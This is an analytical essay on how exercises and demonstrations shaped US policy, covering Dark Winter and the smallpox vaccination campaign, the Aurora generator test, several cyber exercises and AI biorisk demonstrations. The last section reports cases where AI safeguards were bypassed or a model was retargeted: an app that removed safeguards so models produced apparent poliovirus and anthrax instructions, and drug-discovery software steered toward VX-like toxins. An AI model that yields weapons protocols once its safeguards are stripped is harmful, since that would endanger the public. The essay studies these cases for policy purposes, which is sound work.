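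On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the government would also vaccinate people before any attack. The military would vaccinate about 500,000 troops and other personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*. The civilian plan was voluntary and had three stages. The first would cover about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, the second up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and the third, from 2004, any members of the public who insisted. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

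In June 2002 the CDC's vaccine advisers had recommended a much smaller campaign, covering up to 20,000 people who would investigate outbreaks or staff designated smallpox hospitals. They raised this to 500,000 in October, partly because patients would probably go to the nearest emergency department rather than a designated hospital. Their chairman called the new figure a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 100 workers in each of some 5,100 hospitals. White House officials had already suggested the same number, and some people suspected them of pressuring the advisers.

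### Fewer than 40,000 volunteers

Civilian vaccination began on 24 January 2003. After a slow start, between 3,000 and 5,000 people a week received the vaccine, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), a review by a committee that the CDC had asked for advice. Even at 5,000 a week, vaccinating 500,000 people would have taken almost two years.

In late March three vaccinated people, two civilians and one in the military programme, died of heart attacks. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it, and later research found no sign that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart inflammation was a more serious worry. By then doctors had reported two cases among civilians and ten in the military, and the Defense Department judged that the vaccine was probably the cause. Several states suspended vaccination, and by the end of April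 only a few hundred people a week were volunteering. In June the advisers recommended stopping once the response teams were complete.

By the end of 2004 fewer than 40,000 civilians had received the vaccine, under 8 percent of the first-stage target. The second stage never really started. The pace collapsed because of the heart cases, but it had already been far too slow. Some hospitals had refused to take part because they worried about infecting patients with weak immune systems or losing staff to sick leave. Congress didn't create a scheme to compensate people injured by the vaccine until April 2003.

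In a chapter called *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the government had never properly explained why it wanted to vaccinate people in advance, or why so many so quickly. Volunteers knew the vaccine's risks but had little information about the chance of an attack. The committee presumed that senior administration officials had restricted what the CDC could say. It also criticised officials for continuing the programme without reassessing it. It did not judge whether the policy was right, because the CDC had asked only about its implementation.

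The campaign also took staff away from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies reported that it had harmed their other bioterrorism preparations. Some delayed childhood immunisations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one county was trying to control a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time.

### What to credit to the exercise

If Dark Winter changed anything, it was most likely the vaccine stockpile. Its players ran out of vaccine, and its organisers told the vice president about this just before the government bought much more. The anthrax letters would probably have led to a large purchase anyway, since a contract already existed, so the exercise most likely made the order come sooner and perhaps made it bigger.

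Dark Winter's link to the vaccination campaign is weaker. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, referred to the exercise several times, according to Scientific American, and a forecast of a million deaths must have made advance vaccination easier to defend. But the seven lessons the organisers published concerned leaders' ignorance of biological weapons, scarce vaccine, crowded hospitals, and disputes between Washington and the states, and none called for vaccinating people before an attack.

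The approaching war with Iraq more plausibly explains the timing. The administration said Iraq had biological weapons, and the invasion began less than two months after the first civilian vaccinations. Dark Winter's script may have made an Iraqi smallpox attack easier to imagine, though officials already had their own suspicions about Iraq.

O'Toole defended the exercise by saying that it was meant to shock influential people with a plausible crisis for which the country was unprepared, and that it "succeeded magnificently". Keating said afterwards that he had learned of something that could "cause havoc in my state that I know nothing about". The country did have too little vaccine, its hospitals had few isolation rooms, and its leaders had barely thought about quarantine. This is a good defence of holding the exercise, but it doesn't justify using the figure of 3 million cases to set policy.

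The stockpile was a sensible response, and it lasted. Stored vaccine harms nobody, and it can still protect people who receive it within three or four days of exposure, so the government could wait for a case before using it. A lower transmission rate would have made a smaller stockpile defensible, but having enough for everyone also avoids the fights over rationing that preoccupied the players.

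Vaccinating a few tens of thousands of health workers in advance was also defensible, since someone would have to treat the first patients and vaccinate everyone else. Lane himself favoured a core group of about 40,000, close to the number the campaign ended up vaccinating.

The larger plan was an overreaction. The exercise's briefers had warned that as many as one in 5,000 people might suffer a serious, possibly fatal complication. At that rate, vaccinating 10 million people would seriously harm 2,000. At the older rate on the same slide, one in 300,000, it would harm about 33. Ken Alibek, a former head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, argued that widespread vaccination would prevent chaos, because even a small outbreak would be devastating economically and psychologically. But stored vaccine and a plan to deliver it quickly would have provided most of that benefit. Officials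 could have known this in December 2002. They had their advisers' original proposal and a year-old estimate from Gani and Leach that each patient would infect four to six people, and they had no evidence of an imminent attack.

There was also an under-reaction. The exercise was about whether the country could cope with an outbreak, but when the Institute of Medicine committee finished its work in 2005, nobody had systematically assessed whether the country was any better prepared.

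## The Aurora test: a destroyed generator and slow repairs to the grid

In 1997 the NSA's red team argued that it could cause blackouts, but it never touched the power grid. In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested part of that claim for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In an experiment called Aurora, they wrecked a real generator with commands from a laptop.

The generators on a grid all turn in step. Normally a generator may connect only when its voltage rises and falls in time with the grid's. If a circuit breaker disconnects it while its engine is still driving it, it loses its load, speeds up and drifts out of step. If the breaker then reconnects it, a surge of current twists the shaft violently. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a technical report from the US power industry's research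 institute, explains that mechanical stress from several such reconnections damaged the Idaho generator.

The generator weighed 27 tons. The test took nearly a year to plan, cost more than $2 million and lasted three minutes, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, an article based on government records. Joe Weiss, a control-systems engineer who has campaigned on the issue for years, says the generator was rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes and driven by a 5,000-horsepower diesel engine. The engine seized, its coupling to the generator broke up in a cloud of smoke, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit.

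The diesel generator was small by the standards of the grid. The power station generator in EPRI's worked example is more than 200 times as large. According to Weiss, the laboratory's researchers believed a big steam unit would be even easier to damage because its design margins are narrower, but they tested only the diesel.

The result still mattered because, as Weiss said at the time, people had assumed the worst a hacker could do to a plant was to shut it down. Operators can often reverse a shutdown within hours, but a wrecked generator may take months to replace.

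The test didn't show how an attacker would get in, because the engineers already had access. Robert Jamison, a senior DHS official, listed the steps it left out in CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007). An attacker would have to reach the particular control system, find it vulnerable to this kind of attack, get past any basic security, and understand the equipment well enough to damage it.

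The test also did not show that anyone could attack many generators at once. Weiss and others told CNN that simultaneous attacks might black out a large area for months, but this was a hypothesis. The economist Scott Borg estimated that a three-month blackout across a third of the country would cost $700 billion. He assumed the blackout would happen and did not estimate its probability. A year later James Langevin, who chaired the House subcommittee on cyber security, cited the CNN story when he told colleagues that "economists" put the losses at over $700 billion.

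### From restricted briefings to television

DHS approached some utility leaders about the weakness in February 2007, before the test. In March it briefed a committee of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes reliability standards for the grid. But DHS barred the committee's members from telling other utilities, according to Security Management's *Slow Going in Utility Cybersecurity*. Officials also briefed the House Homeland Security Committee that month.

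The laboratory made a video for senior policymakers, marked "Official Use Only". An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Vice President Dick Cheney had watched it, as he had watched the Dark Winter tapes. The agency's story, which Electricity Forum reprinted as *Video Shows Hacker Hit on Power Grid*, appeared in late September 2007, when CNN broadcast the footage. Amit Yoran, a former government cyber security chief, said that talking about "bits and bytes" had less impact than "seeing something catch fire".

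The film gave viewers a poor idea of what needed fixing. The weakness was a gap in the equipment that protects machines from electrical faults, and no software patch could close it everywhere. The Associated Press called the diesel generator an "enormous turbine" and reported that a programming flaw had been "quietly fixed". Jamison claimed only that "a lot of risk has been taken off the table".

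### Advice that utilities could ignore

The industry had known about the problem for three months by the time of the broadcast. On 20 June the nuclear sector required all its members to make short-, medium- and long-term fixes. On 21 June NERC sent the rest of the electricity industry an advisory that recommended similar action. *Statement of James R. Langevin* (2008) attributes the difference to regulation. The nuclear regulator could give orders about cyber security, but no mandatory cyber standards yet applied to other utilities. By September the government said that every nuclear plant had put its measures in place.

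At a House hearing on 17 October, NERC testified, citing a survey, that companies covering about 75 percent of the transmission grid had made or begun the fixes. Langevin's committee later found that NERC did not send out the survey until two days after the hearing. NERC's staff then suggested that the information came from a meeting in St. Louis that September, but nobody the committee asked could confirm this. At the next hearing, Langevin said that one could search far and wide and "not find a more disorganized, ineffective response". He also blamed press leaks, utilities' half-hearted efforts, and DHS's withholding of technical details (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security*, 2008).

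When the survey did go out, it asked only whether a company's plans were complete, in progress or not being carried out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, wanted to compel fuller answers. Trade associations worried that sensitive information would leak, so FERC's staff settled for voluntary interviews with 30 utilities. Most of the interviews lasted six to eight hours.

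Kelliher (2008), in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats*, reported the results to Congress as FERC's chairman. Almost every utility had made some progress, and all of them wanted more technical information about the attack and how to prevent it, but "in large part, the Aurora threat remains". At the same hearing, Dingell (2008), in *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*, said that only two or three of the 30 had dealt with the problem adequately. Both accounts can be true, because a company can start on a list of fixes without finishing the ones that matter. Utilities that agreed to a day of questions may also have been more diligent than the rest.

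Kelliher argued that neither of his two tools worked. Advisories were quick, but utilities didn't have to follow them. Mandatory standards took years, because NERC's members had to draft them and approve them by a two-thirds vote, and FERC could only accept them or send them back. Congress had designed this process after blackouts that began with trees touching power lines, not deliberate attacks, and the drafts were public, so attackers could read them.

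FERC approved the first mandatory cyber standards in January 2008, with full compliance due in 2010. But NERC had submitted them in August 2006, before the Aurora test, so they were not a response to it. The standards also let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" and decide for themselves which of their equipment was critical. FERC ordered NERC to tighten these provisions, which meant going through the same slow process again.

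Aurora's clearest institutional effect was a mundane improvement in NERC's ability to reach companies. In June 2007 NERC had no complete contact list for the companies it was trying to warn. By May 2008 it had contacts for all 1,800 owners, operators and users of the main grid, and a formal system for issuing alerts.

Congress never gave FERC the emergency powers that Kelliher wanted. A 2009 House bill would have let FERC order temporary measures if the president declared an imminent cyber threat. For longer-term weaknesses, Defense Daily reported, the bill would have allowed new standards only for Aurora and related remote-access problems. Aurora was the one weakness legislators had seen on film, and the bill would have left unrelated ones to the old process. The House passed a different bill, the GRID Act, in 2010, but the Senate did not.

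NERC tried again on 13 October 2010 with a second alert, which included new engineering data. Utilities had to report their progress by 13 December, and then every six months until they had finished (NERC, 2010). Only the reporting was compulsory, and the alert stated that failing to follow the recommendation would not be sufficient grounds for enforcement. The trade press nevertheless took it as an order to fix the problem, as in SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*.

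### Secrecy as an obstacle to repair

DHS had chosen the "official use" marking over a Secret classification so that private companies could help with the repairs. Its spokeswoman later said the department hadn't rushed to spread the information because doing so might have created a threat where none existed. This is a reasonable worry about any flaw that takes years to fix, and it could justify a few months' delay while experts wrote the advisory.

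The sensitivity of the Aurora details doesn't justify how slowly they reached the people who needed them. Tim Roxey, NERC's specialist on Aurora, said in 2010 that when the first advisory went out "we didn't have access to all the engineering details", which caused a lot of confusion. NERC and its federal partners didn't finish a restricted technical library for utilities until that autumn, more than three years after the test. In December 2011 EPRI still described the threat as "little known by most utility protection and control staff", the people most likely to have to fix it. Even Weiss, in Control Global's *What is Aurora and why is it a risk to grid reliability* (2012), declined to go into technical details because of how the information was marked.

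The basic physics was never secret. Weiss says that every first-year electrical engineering student learns it, and the American Transmission Company noted in a 2011 presentation, ATC (2011), that accidental reconnections had been breaking motors and generators for years. An attacker could therefore learn the principle from a textbook and see its effect on CNN, while utility engineers struggled to find out which machines were at risk and how to protect them. A restricted library in 2007 would have spared the engineers three years of guesswork without revealing anything more to the public.

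The secrecy ended by accident in 2014. A member of the public asked DHS for its files on Operation Aurora, an unrelated series of foreign cyber attacks, and DHS instead sent him the video and 840 pages about the generator test.

### The dispute over the test and the remedy

When the video came out, Stan Johnson, a manager at NERC, said it was "not a realistic representation of how the power system would operate". Other sceptics believed that existing protective equipment would stop such an attack, or that the laboratory had rigged the test.

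Weiss and three co-authors replied in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* that experts in protective equipment had planned the test to reflect real conditions and had not disabled any safety devices. They said the damage happened because existing protection doesn't react fast enough. Weiss later published comments from industry participants in the test in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020). One thought that any competent protection engineer could get the same results "if provided access and the desire to do so".

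That condition explains much of the disagreement. The evidence favours Weiss on whether the machine and its protection were realistic. But few attackers are protection engineers who want to destroy generators and can already control them, and Johnson was talking about the behaviour of the whole power system. In 2019 the security company Dragos still judged that producing an Aurora-like effect by directly manipulating equipment was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". Weiss quotes this as an example of how badly people misunderstand the problem.

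By 2011 the engineers were mostly arguing about the remedy. Two manufacturers sold devices that detect when a machine is falling out of step and disconnect it before the grid can twist it. A study by the consultancy Quanta Technology, commissioned by the utility Dominion, found that the devices were prone to operate when they shouldn't, particularly when the grid's frequency was abnormal. Such an error could disconnect a healthy generator during a disturbance, when its power is most needed. According to EPRI's report, which Quanta also prepared, these errors are hard to avoid because the device has to infer from changes in frequency and timing that a generator has separated from the grid, and a large but ordinary change in demand can produce similar readings.

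Weiss answered in Control Global's *Latest Aurora information* that Quanta had tested the devices against conditions they weren't meant for, such as slowly developing faults, which other equipment already handles. He said laboratory trials had found no undue risk to the grid. The Defense Department, which depends on commercial power for its bases, was also trying the devices in real plants in monitoring mode, where they recorded what they would have done but couldn't disconnect anything. Meanwhile, several utilities cited the Quanta study as their reason not to install the devices.

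Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Dominion was a potential buyer and Weiss worked on the Defense Department's programme. But Quanta's engineers did not deny the danger. *Aurora Vulnerability* (Bernabeu and Katiraei, 2011) describes a real gap in protection that can permanently damage a generator. Weiss insists that only new hardware can close it, while EPRI also lists ways to stop breakers from reconnecting machines out of step. A utility could reasonably have preferred these methods to a device that might misfire, but that preference did not justify doing nothing.

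### Who would pay

Weiss and his co-authors estimated that a device costs less than a few thousand dollars. The American Transmission Company estimated about $10,000, including installation. Weiss and his co-authors also estimated that a small utility with 20 substations might need 10 to 80 devices, and a very large one as many as 24,000. At $10,000 each, the devices would cost the small utility $100,000 to $800,000 and the large one up to $240 million.

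Much of the benefit of the protective devices would go to the utility's customers, because the same twisting force can wreck the motors in their factories. The co-authors say that a large industrial site can lose over $1 million a day while it is shut, and that replacing equipment can easily take months. Spending $800,000 to protect a factory that would lose $90 million in a 90-day shutdown is worthwhile if it removes a risk of about 1 percent. But the utility, not the factory, would pay for the devices. No rule required either of them to act, and many customers did not know they were exposed.

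NERC's first advisory made this worse. It told utilities to classify equipment that could cause an Aurora event as critical, which would bring it under the new mandatory standards, with their paperwork and audits. A company that found the problem could therefore end up with more regulation than one that never looked. Weiss claims in Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* that many utilities refused even a phone call with the Defense Department so they could say they didn't know.

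Utilities' response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial equipment, suggests that the lack of a requirement mattered a great deal. In 2013 two congressmen, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, asked more than 150 utilities about their security. Among the investor-owned companies that answered, 91 percent complied with the mandatory standards against Stuxnet, but only 21 percent had taken the voluntary measures, according to a report from Markey's office. The voluntary measures may have been harder or less useful, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

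In September 2013, more than six years after the test, Weiss and his co-authors counted only two utilities that were installing the protective hardware. The latest available figure is from November 2020, when Weiss wrote that only two utilities had ever taken part in the Defense Department's programme. About 1,900 companies had received the 2010 alert. The count understates how many utilities acted, because it leaves out those that tightened access to their controls, adjusted existing equipment or tested devices on their own.

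No confirmed Aurora attack has followed the test. Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 by opening breakers remotely, which showed that outsiders could get that kind of access, but they didn't reconnect anything out of step. In Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020), Weiss points to a turbine wrecked in Iran in 2009 and motors damaged at an American data centre. He accepts that a grid accident could have wrecked the turbine, and he doesn't know whether the damage to the motors was deliberate.

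The government and the industry under-reacted to Aurora. They could have given engineers the details in 2007 and protected the machines that were hardest to replace, at a small cost compared with the possible losses. The case for fitting a device at every substation was much weaker, because nobody had a good estimate of how likely an attack was or how often the devices would misfire. In November 2020 Weiss gave an online talk about Aurora to 24 people. Only the former DHS official responsible for the test and the head of one of the two utility projects already knew about it.

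## Exercises that changed little: Cyber Storm, Cyber ShockWave and the 2012 Senate simulation

Eligible Receiver led to a Pentagon task force, and the Aurora test led to at least a contact list and an alert system for the power industry. Three other cyber exercises, held between 2006 and 2012, had less effect. All three simulated an attack that disrupted large parts of American life, and two involved very senior people, but it is hard to trace a new law or agency to any of them.

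### Cyber Storm and its 66 follow-up tasks

DHS held Cyber Storm in February 2006, a year before the generator test. It cost about $3.7 million and was the first large national cyber exercise. In the scenario, attackers used telecommunications networks to disrupt energy and transport. Staff from federal agencies, three states, four foreign countries and more than 100 public and private organisations responded, mostly on a separate network to avoid disturbing real systems.

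The exercise mainly tested how participants shared information and coordinated. They coped with single incidents but struggled to see how several fitted together. US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team, received so many reports and questions that it had trouble analysing the attacks while keeping everyone informed. Participants were also confused by getting several alerts about the same problem.

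DHS drew eight lessons from this and listed 66 tasks to address them. Two years later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the list in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). DHS had completed 42 of the tasks and said it had finished one more but couldn't prove it. Another 16 were under way without a completion date, and DHS planned to do the other 7 later. DHS replied that many of the unfinished tasks had no natural end or depended on other organisations. GAO disagreed because most were finite jobs, such as issuing guidance on what to tell the public during an attack.

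By then DHS had held Cyber Storm II, in March 2008, for $6.4 million. Participants told the auditors they had a much better idea of whom to contact than two years earlier. But one company didn't know how to reach US-CERT during the exercise, and others never heard that US-CERT had raised its alert level. Many of the problems resembled those of 2006.

DHS eventually completed all 66 tasks, and had shown the GAO this by September 2010, before Cyber Storm III. Cyber Storm did therefore lead to some changes, though slowly. But many of the tasks were meetings, requests for equipment and revisions to procedures. Completing them showed that DHS had done what it promised, but was much weaker evidence that it would handle a real attack better.

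Participants had asked for smaller, more frequent exercises. One official complained that the "doomsday" scenarios made it hard to test responses to less dramatic attacks. DHS sponsored some smaller regional exercises but kept the large format. Cyber Storm VIII, in March 2022, had over 2,000 participants, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022).

### Cyber ShockWave

On 16 February 2010, ten former officials met in a Washington hotel to play the president's advisers in front of CNN's cameras. Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, played the national security adviser, and Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the attorney general. They did not know the plot in advance.

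According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the think tank that organised *Cyber ShockWave*, the plot begins after millions of people have downloaded a free basketball app that contains spyware. Their phones start sending a video of soldiers in Red Square to everyone in their contact lists, and the traffic knocks out phone service for 20 million people, then 30 million. Investigators trace the attack to a server in Irkutsk, Russia, which may be only a relay. A cyber attack then disables the system utilities use to trade electricity. The grid is already short of fuel after a hurricane and strained by a heat wave. Explosions hit substations in two states, and more than 10 million customers lose power.

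The players spent much of their time on what the president could legally do. They discussed seizing phone networks and quarantining people's phones, and Gorelick pointed out that in an extreme crisis a president can act first and explain himself to Congress later. By the end they had decided that the president might have to nationalise the utilities and call out the National Guard.

Marcus Sachs, director of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, was in the studio audience. In *Cyber Shockwave*, Sachs (2010) objected that a phone app was "not likely" to bring down landlines, air traffic control, the stock exchange and the power grid one after another. He also complained that the players ignored the private companies that own the networks until well into the second hour, and he feared that ordinary viewers would think the scenario was real. The map shown as the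 failing power grid was actually a map of highways.

Richard Bejtlich, a security blogger, thought this kind of criticism was short-sighted. He argued that any disaster affecting millions of people would have served the purpose, and that the players' poor grasp of how malicious software spreads was realistic. Security researchers at Cisco Talos quoted this defence and replied that almost nothing in the players' response was specific to a cyber attack. The players talked about looting, retaliation and presidential powers, and would have said much the same about a solar storm. The event tested how former officials think about emergency powers and did not test whether the country could stop an attack.

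The sponsors, which had an interest in the subject, were General Dynamics Advanced Information Systems, Georgetown University, PayPal, Southern Company, Symantec and SMobile Systems, which sold security software for phones. SMobile executives helped design the event, and on the day it took place the company launched a phone security package, citing the "disturbing vulnerabilities that were exposed". But the simulation exposed no phone vulnerabilities, because the infected app was part of the script. A Symantec spokesman said in TechNewsWorld's *US Cybersecurity Hypothetically Pathetic* that smartphones were "a good way to get people thinking" about the vulnerability of infrastructure.

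In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2012) complained more generally about commercial and military interests in cyber security. They compared the warnings about cyber threats to the case for invading Iraq and asked for better evidence before the government spent more.

Some viewers drew the opposite lesson from the one the organisers intended. One commenter on Sachs's article called the programme "the most scary thing I have seen since the actual 9/11 attacks" because of the officials, not the hackers. The organisers followed up with a briefing on Capitol Hill.

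### The 2012 Senate simulation

On 7 March 2012, the Obama administration showed senators a classified simulation of an attack on New York City's power supply during a summer heat wave. The presenters included the homeland security secretary and the heads of the FBI and the NSA. All 100 senators were invited, and an aide estimated that 25 to 30 came, according to The Hill's *White House simulates cyberattack for senators in push for more regulation*.

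The White House wanted votes for the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill by Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins. It would have let DHS set security standards for companies that run critical infrastructure. John McCain and other Republicans had a rival bill that encouraged companies to share information about threats but imposed no new rules.

The simulation impressed people who already supported the bill. Collins called it "very compelling". Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, said it helped by getting many senators to think about the same thing at once, but that it hadn't persuaded him to back either bill. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a sponsor of the rival bill, still objected to a "big new bureaucracy", according to the Bangor Daily News article *Mock cyber attack on New York used by administration* (2012). The same article quotes Joe Weiss, the campaigner on Aurora, as saying hackers could cause blackouts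 of nine to 18 months. The blackout of August 2003 lasted up to four days.

Few senators needed persuading to debate the subject. On 26 July they voted 84 to 11 to take up the bill, as Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012) records. On 2 August, supporters needed 60 votes to end the debate and got 52, with 46 against. The Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) lists Blunt, Hutchison and McCain among the opponents. It also lists Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, but he immediately moved to reconsider the vote, which Senate rules allow only a senator on the winning side to do. Counting Reid as a supporter, the bill was seven votes short. Five Republicans voted to end the debate, and five Democrats besides Reid voted against.

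The US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. It objected to how much authority the bill gave the government and, according to SC Magazine, feared that it would burden business too heavily. AT&T had told a House hearing on the day of the simulation that attackers change their methods constantly, so fixed rules could hinder real improvements. Lawmakers also disagreed about privacy, as Congressional Digest noted. Republicans complained that Democrats were rushing the bill, and senators from both parties tried to attach amendments, including unrelated ones on ammunition clips and the repeal of Obama's health care law.

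The simulation couldn't resolve most of these objections. It showed senators what a successful attack might look like, but they were arguing about whether federal standards would prevent one, and at what cost. Letters of support from the head of the NSA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs didn't save the bill either (Rosenzweig, *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, 2012).

The bill's sponsors had already made its standards voluntary before the August vote, according to Power Magazine. The bill failed then and again in November, and Obama put some of its ideas into an executive order in February 2013. It is unclear how much the defeat mattered, since most utilities had ignored voluntary advice on Aurora and Stuxnet.

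Members of Congress still take part in such exercises. In July 2026 CSIS ran one for House members in which China surrounds Taiwan and its hackers disrupt American ports, railways and airports, partly with AI. One purpose, according to CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), was to examine what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The exercise assumed that capability, so it couldn't show how soon China would have it. Representative Michael McCaul said beforehand that China was three to five months behind, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

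### Authority, money and surprise

Whether anybody had the authority to act on the results seems to have mattered most. The Defense Department could create its task force after Eligible Receiver because the networks were its own. DHS could rewrite its own procedures after Cyber Storm, but it couldn't order power or phone companies to do anything. No one took part in Cyber ShockWave as a serving official, and the organisers addressed their findings to policymakers in general. The Senate had the authority to act in 2012, but only if 60 members agreed.

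Disagreement about who should pay also hurt the Cybersecurity Act. As with Aurora, companies would have paid much of the cost of protecting the public. Making the standards voluntary should have answered much of this objection, but the bill still didn't win enough votes. Businesses may have expected the standards to become compulsory later, or they may have cared more about keeping the government out of their networks than about the cost.

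A narrower remedy would probably have had a better chance of becoming law. Open Legal Blog Archive's *What happened to the cybersecurity bill* (2012) noted that the House passed an information-sharing bill with substantial Democratic support. Congress enacted an information-sharing law in 2015. Cyber ShockWave's organisers, by contrast, called for clearer roles in government, new legal powers, a deterrence policy and public education, and suggested considering international rules and compulsory antivirus software. But a narrow remedy can still miss the problem, since sharing information about threats would not by itself have protected New York's power supply.

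Surprise was probably less important. The players in Cyber ShockWave didn't know what was coming, but the exercise changed little. Dark Winter's organisers got their hearing with the vice president after the attacks of 11 September, and not because their script was more surprising. Hackers attacked Citigroup and Lockheed Martin in 2011, which helped put cyber security on the Senate's agenda, but neither attack blacked out a city.

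### GridEx and Liberty Eclipse

Two recurring exercises get much less attention but train the people who would have to respond. One is Liberty Eclipse, which the Department of Energy runs on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. It grew out of a 2018 military research project on restarting the grid after a cyber attack, and the first full-scale version took place in 2022.

In the exercise described in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026), a red team led by a researcher from the Idaho National Laboratory, which carried out the Aurora test, spends months designing attacks. Utility staff then spend five days defending a real but isolated grid with the tools they use at work. The attacks range from clumsy break-ins and data theft to a stealthy intrusion meant to cause specific physical effects. More than 300 people took part on the island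 in the latest round. A manager from Los Angeles's power utility called it "immediately applicable to our day-to-day operations". The article comes from one of the laboratories involved and offers testimony rather than a measurement of how much the defenders improved, but they did at least practise against real attacks on real equipment.

NERC has run GridEx every two years since 2011. Utilities test their emergency plans against a common scenario, and executives and officials hold a separate tabletop exercise. *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*, in Daily Energy Insider, reports that the executives met again after the 2023 exercise to agree on the recommendations, and that some participants had begun to carry them out. Security Magazine credits the series with improving crisis communications across the industry.

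Only 252 organisations joined GridEx VII, the fewest since 2013, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report*. Earlier reports had recommended bringing in more small utilities and Canadian partners, so NERC offered easier ways to take part. More than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII in November 2025, and participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70 percent, SecurityWeek reported.

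NERC published its findings from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. In one scenario, drones attacked a nuclear plant's switchyard and a transformer station. Utility Dive reports that utilities can detect drones but can deal with them only once they are on the ground, because federal rules treat drones as aircraft. NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to identify technology that utilities could legally use and to clarify what help they would provide. It also asked defence installations to work out with the industry how much they depend on the grid, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

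These findings have so far led mainly to requests. Utilities need the government's permission to bring down a drone, however often they rehearse their response, and their trade association is seeking that permission for drones that enter their airspace. Congress had already expanded police powers against drones in December 2025, before NERC's report came out.

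## AI and biological weapons: from alarming demonstrations to controlled trials

The organisers of Dark Winter assumed that terrorists had grown enough smallpox to attack three cities, and did not examine whether they could. Since 2022, several demonstrations have addressed that question by suggesting that AI could help people make a chemical or biological weapon.

The first demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company whose software was normally set to avoid toxic molecules. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that when they made it search for them instead, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that the software predicted would be deadlier. The team made none of them, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. Someone who knows a molecule's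 structure also still needs the ingredients and skill to produce it. People still cite the demonstration in arguments about chatbots and biological weapons, although it involved toxic chemicals, specialised software and expert users.

In a 2023 class exercise at MIT, students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no control group, so nobody knows how much the students would have found with a search engine. The students also did no laboratory work.

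In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a box of about a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. His firm had been testing the AI company Anthropic's chatbot for biological risks. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had helped with the recipe. The box vividly showed that the ingredients were obtainable, at least for a professional biochemist, but it did not demonstrate the assembly, which requires most of the laboratory skill.

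More recently Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, built an app that got popular AI models to produce what appeared to be step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The app had a friendly interface and removed any safeguards the models had. Officials in Washington saw it in private, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. An official usually can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work just by reading it. Hansen also gave a private demonstration to States Newsroom, whose article quotes an expert who had a different worry, that untrained people might cause accidents, and who compared it to "letting loose teenagers in the lab".

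All four demonstrations concerned the capability step of the path to harm, and mostly the part of it that consists of information.

### From the briefings to an executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about half a year after Casagrande's briefing. The order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than a set amount of computation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, that threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also called for a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and the White House published one in April 2024. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that checked orders for dangerous sequences and verified who their customers were.

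Casagrande's briefing may well have helped get biology into the order, but the evidence is mostly the timing. The health department had issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and biosecurity specialists had wanted something stronger for years. The AI demonstrations probably gave an old proposal a new justification when the White House was drafting an order anyway.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. In May 2025 a new order required officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That July the administration's AI Action Plan again called for compulsory screening by the suppliers of federally funded institutions. It also gave a large role in testing frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Why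 do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) welcomes both measures. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* objects that the same administration proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI.

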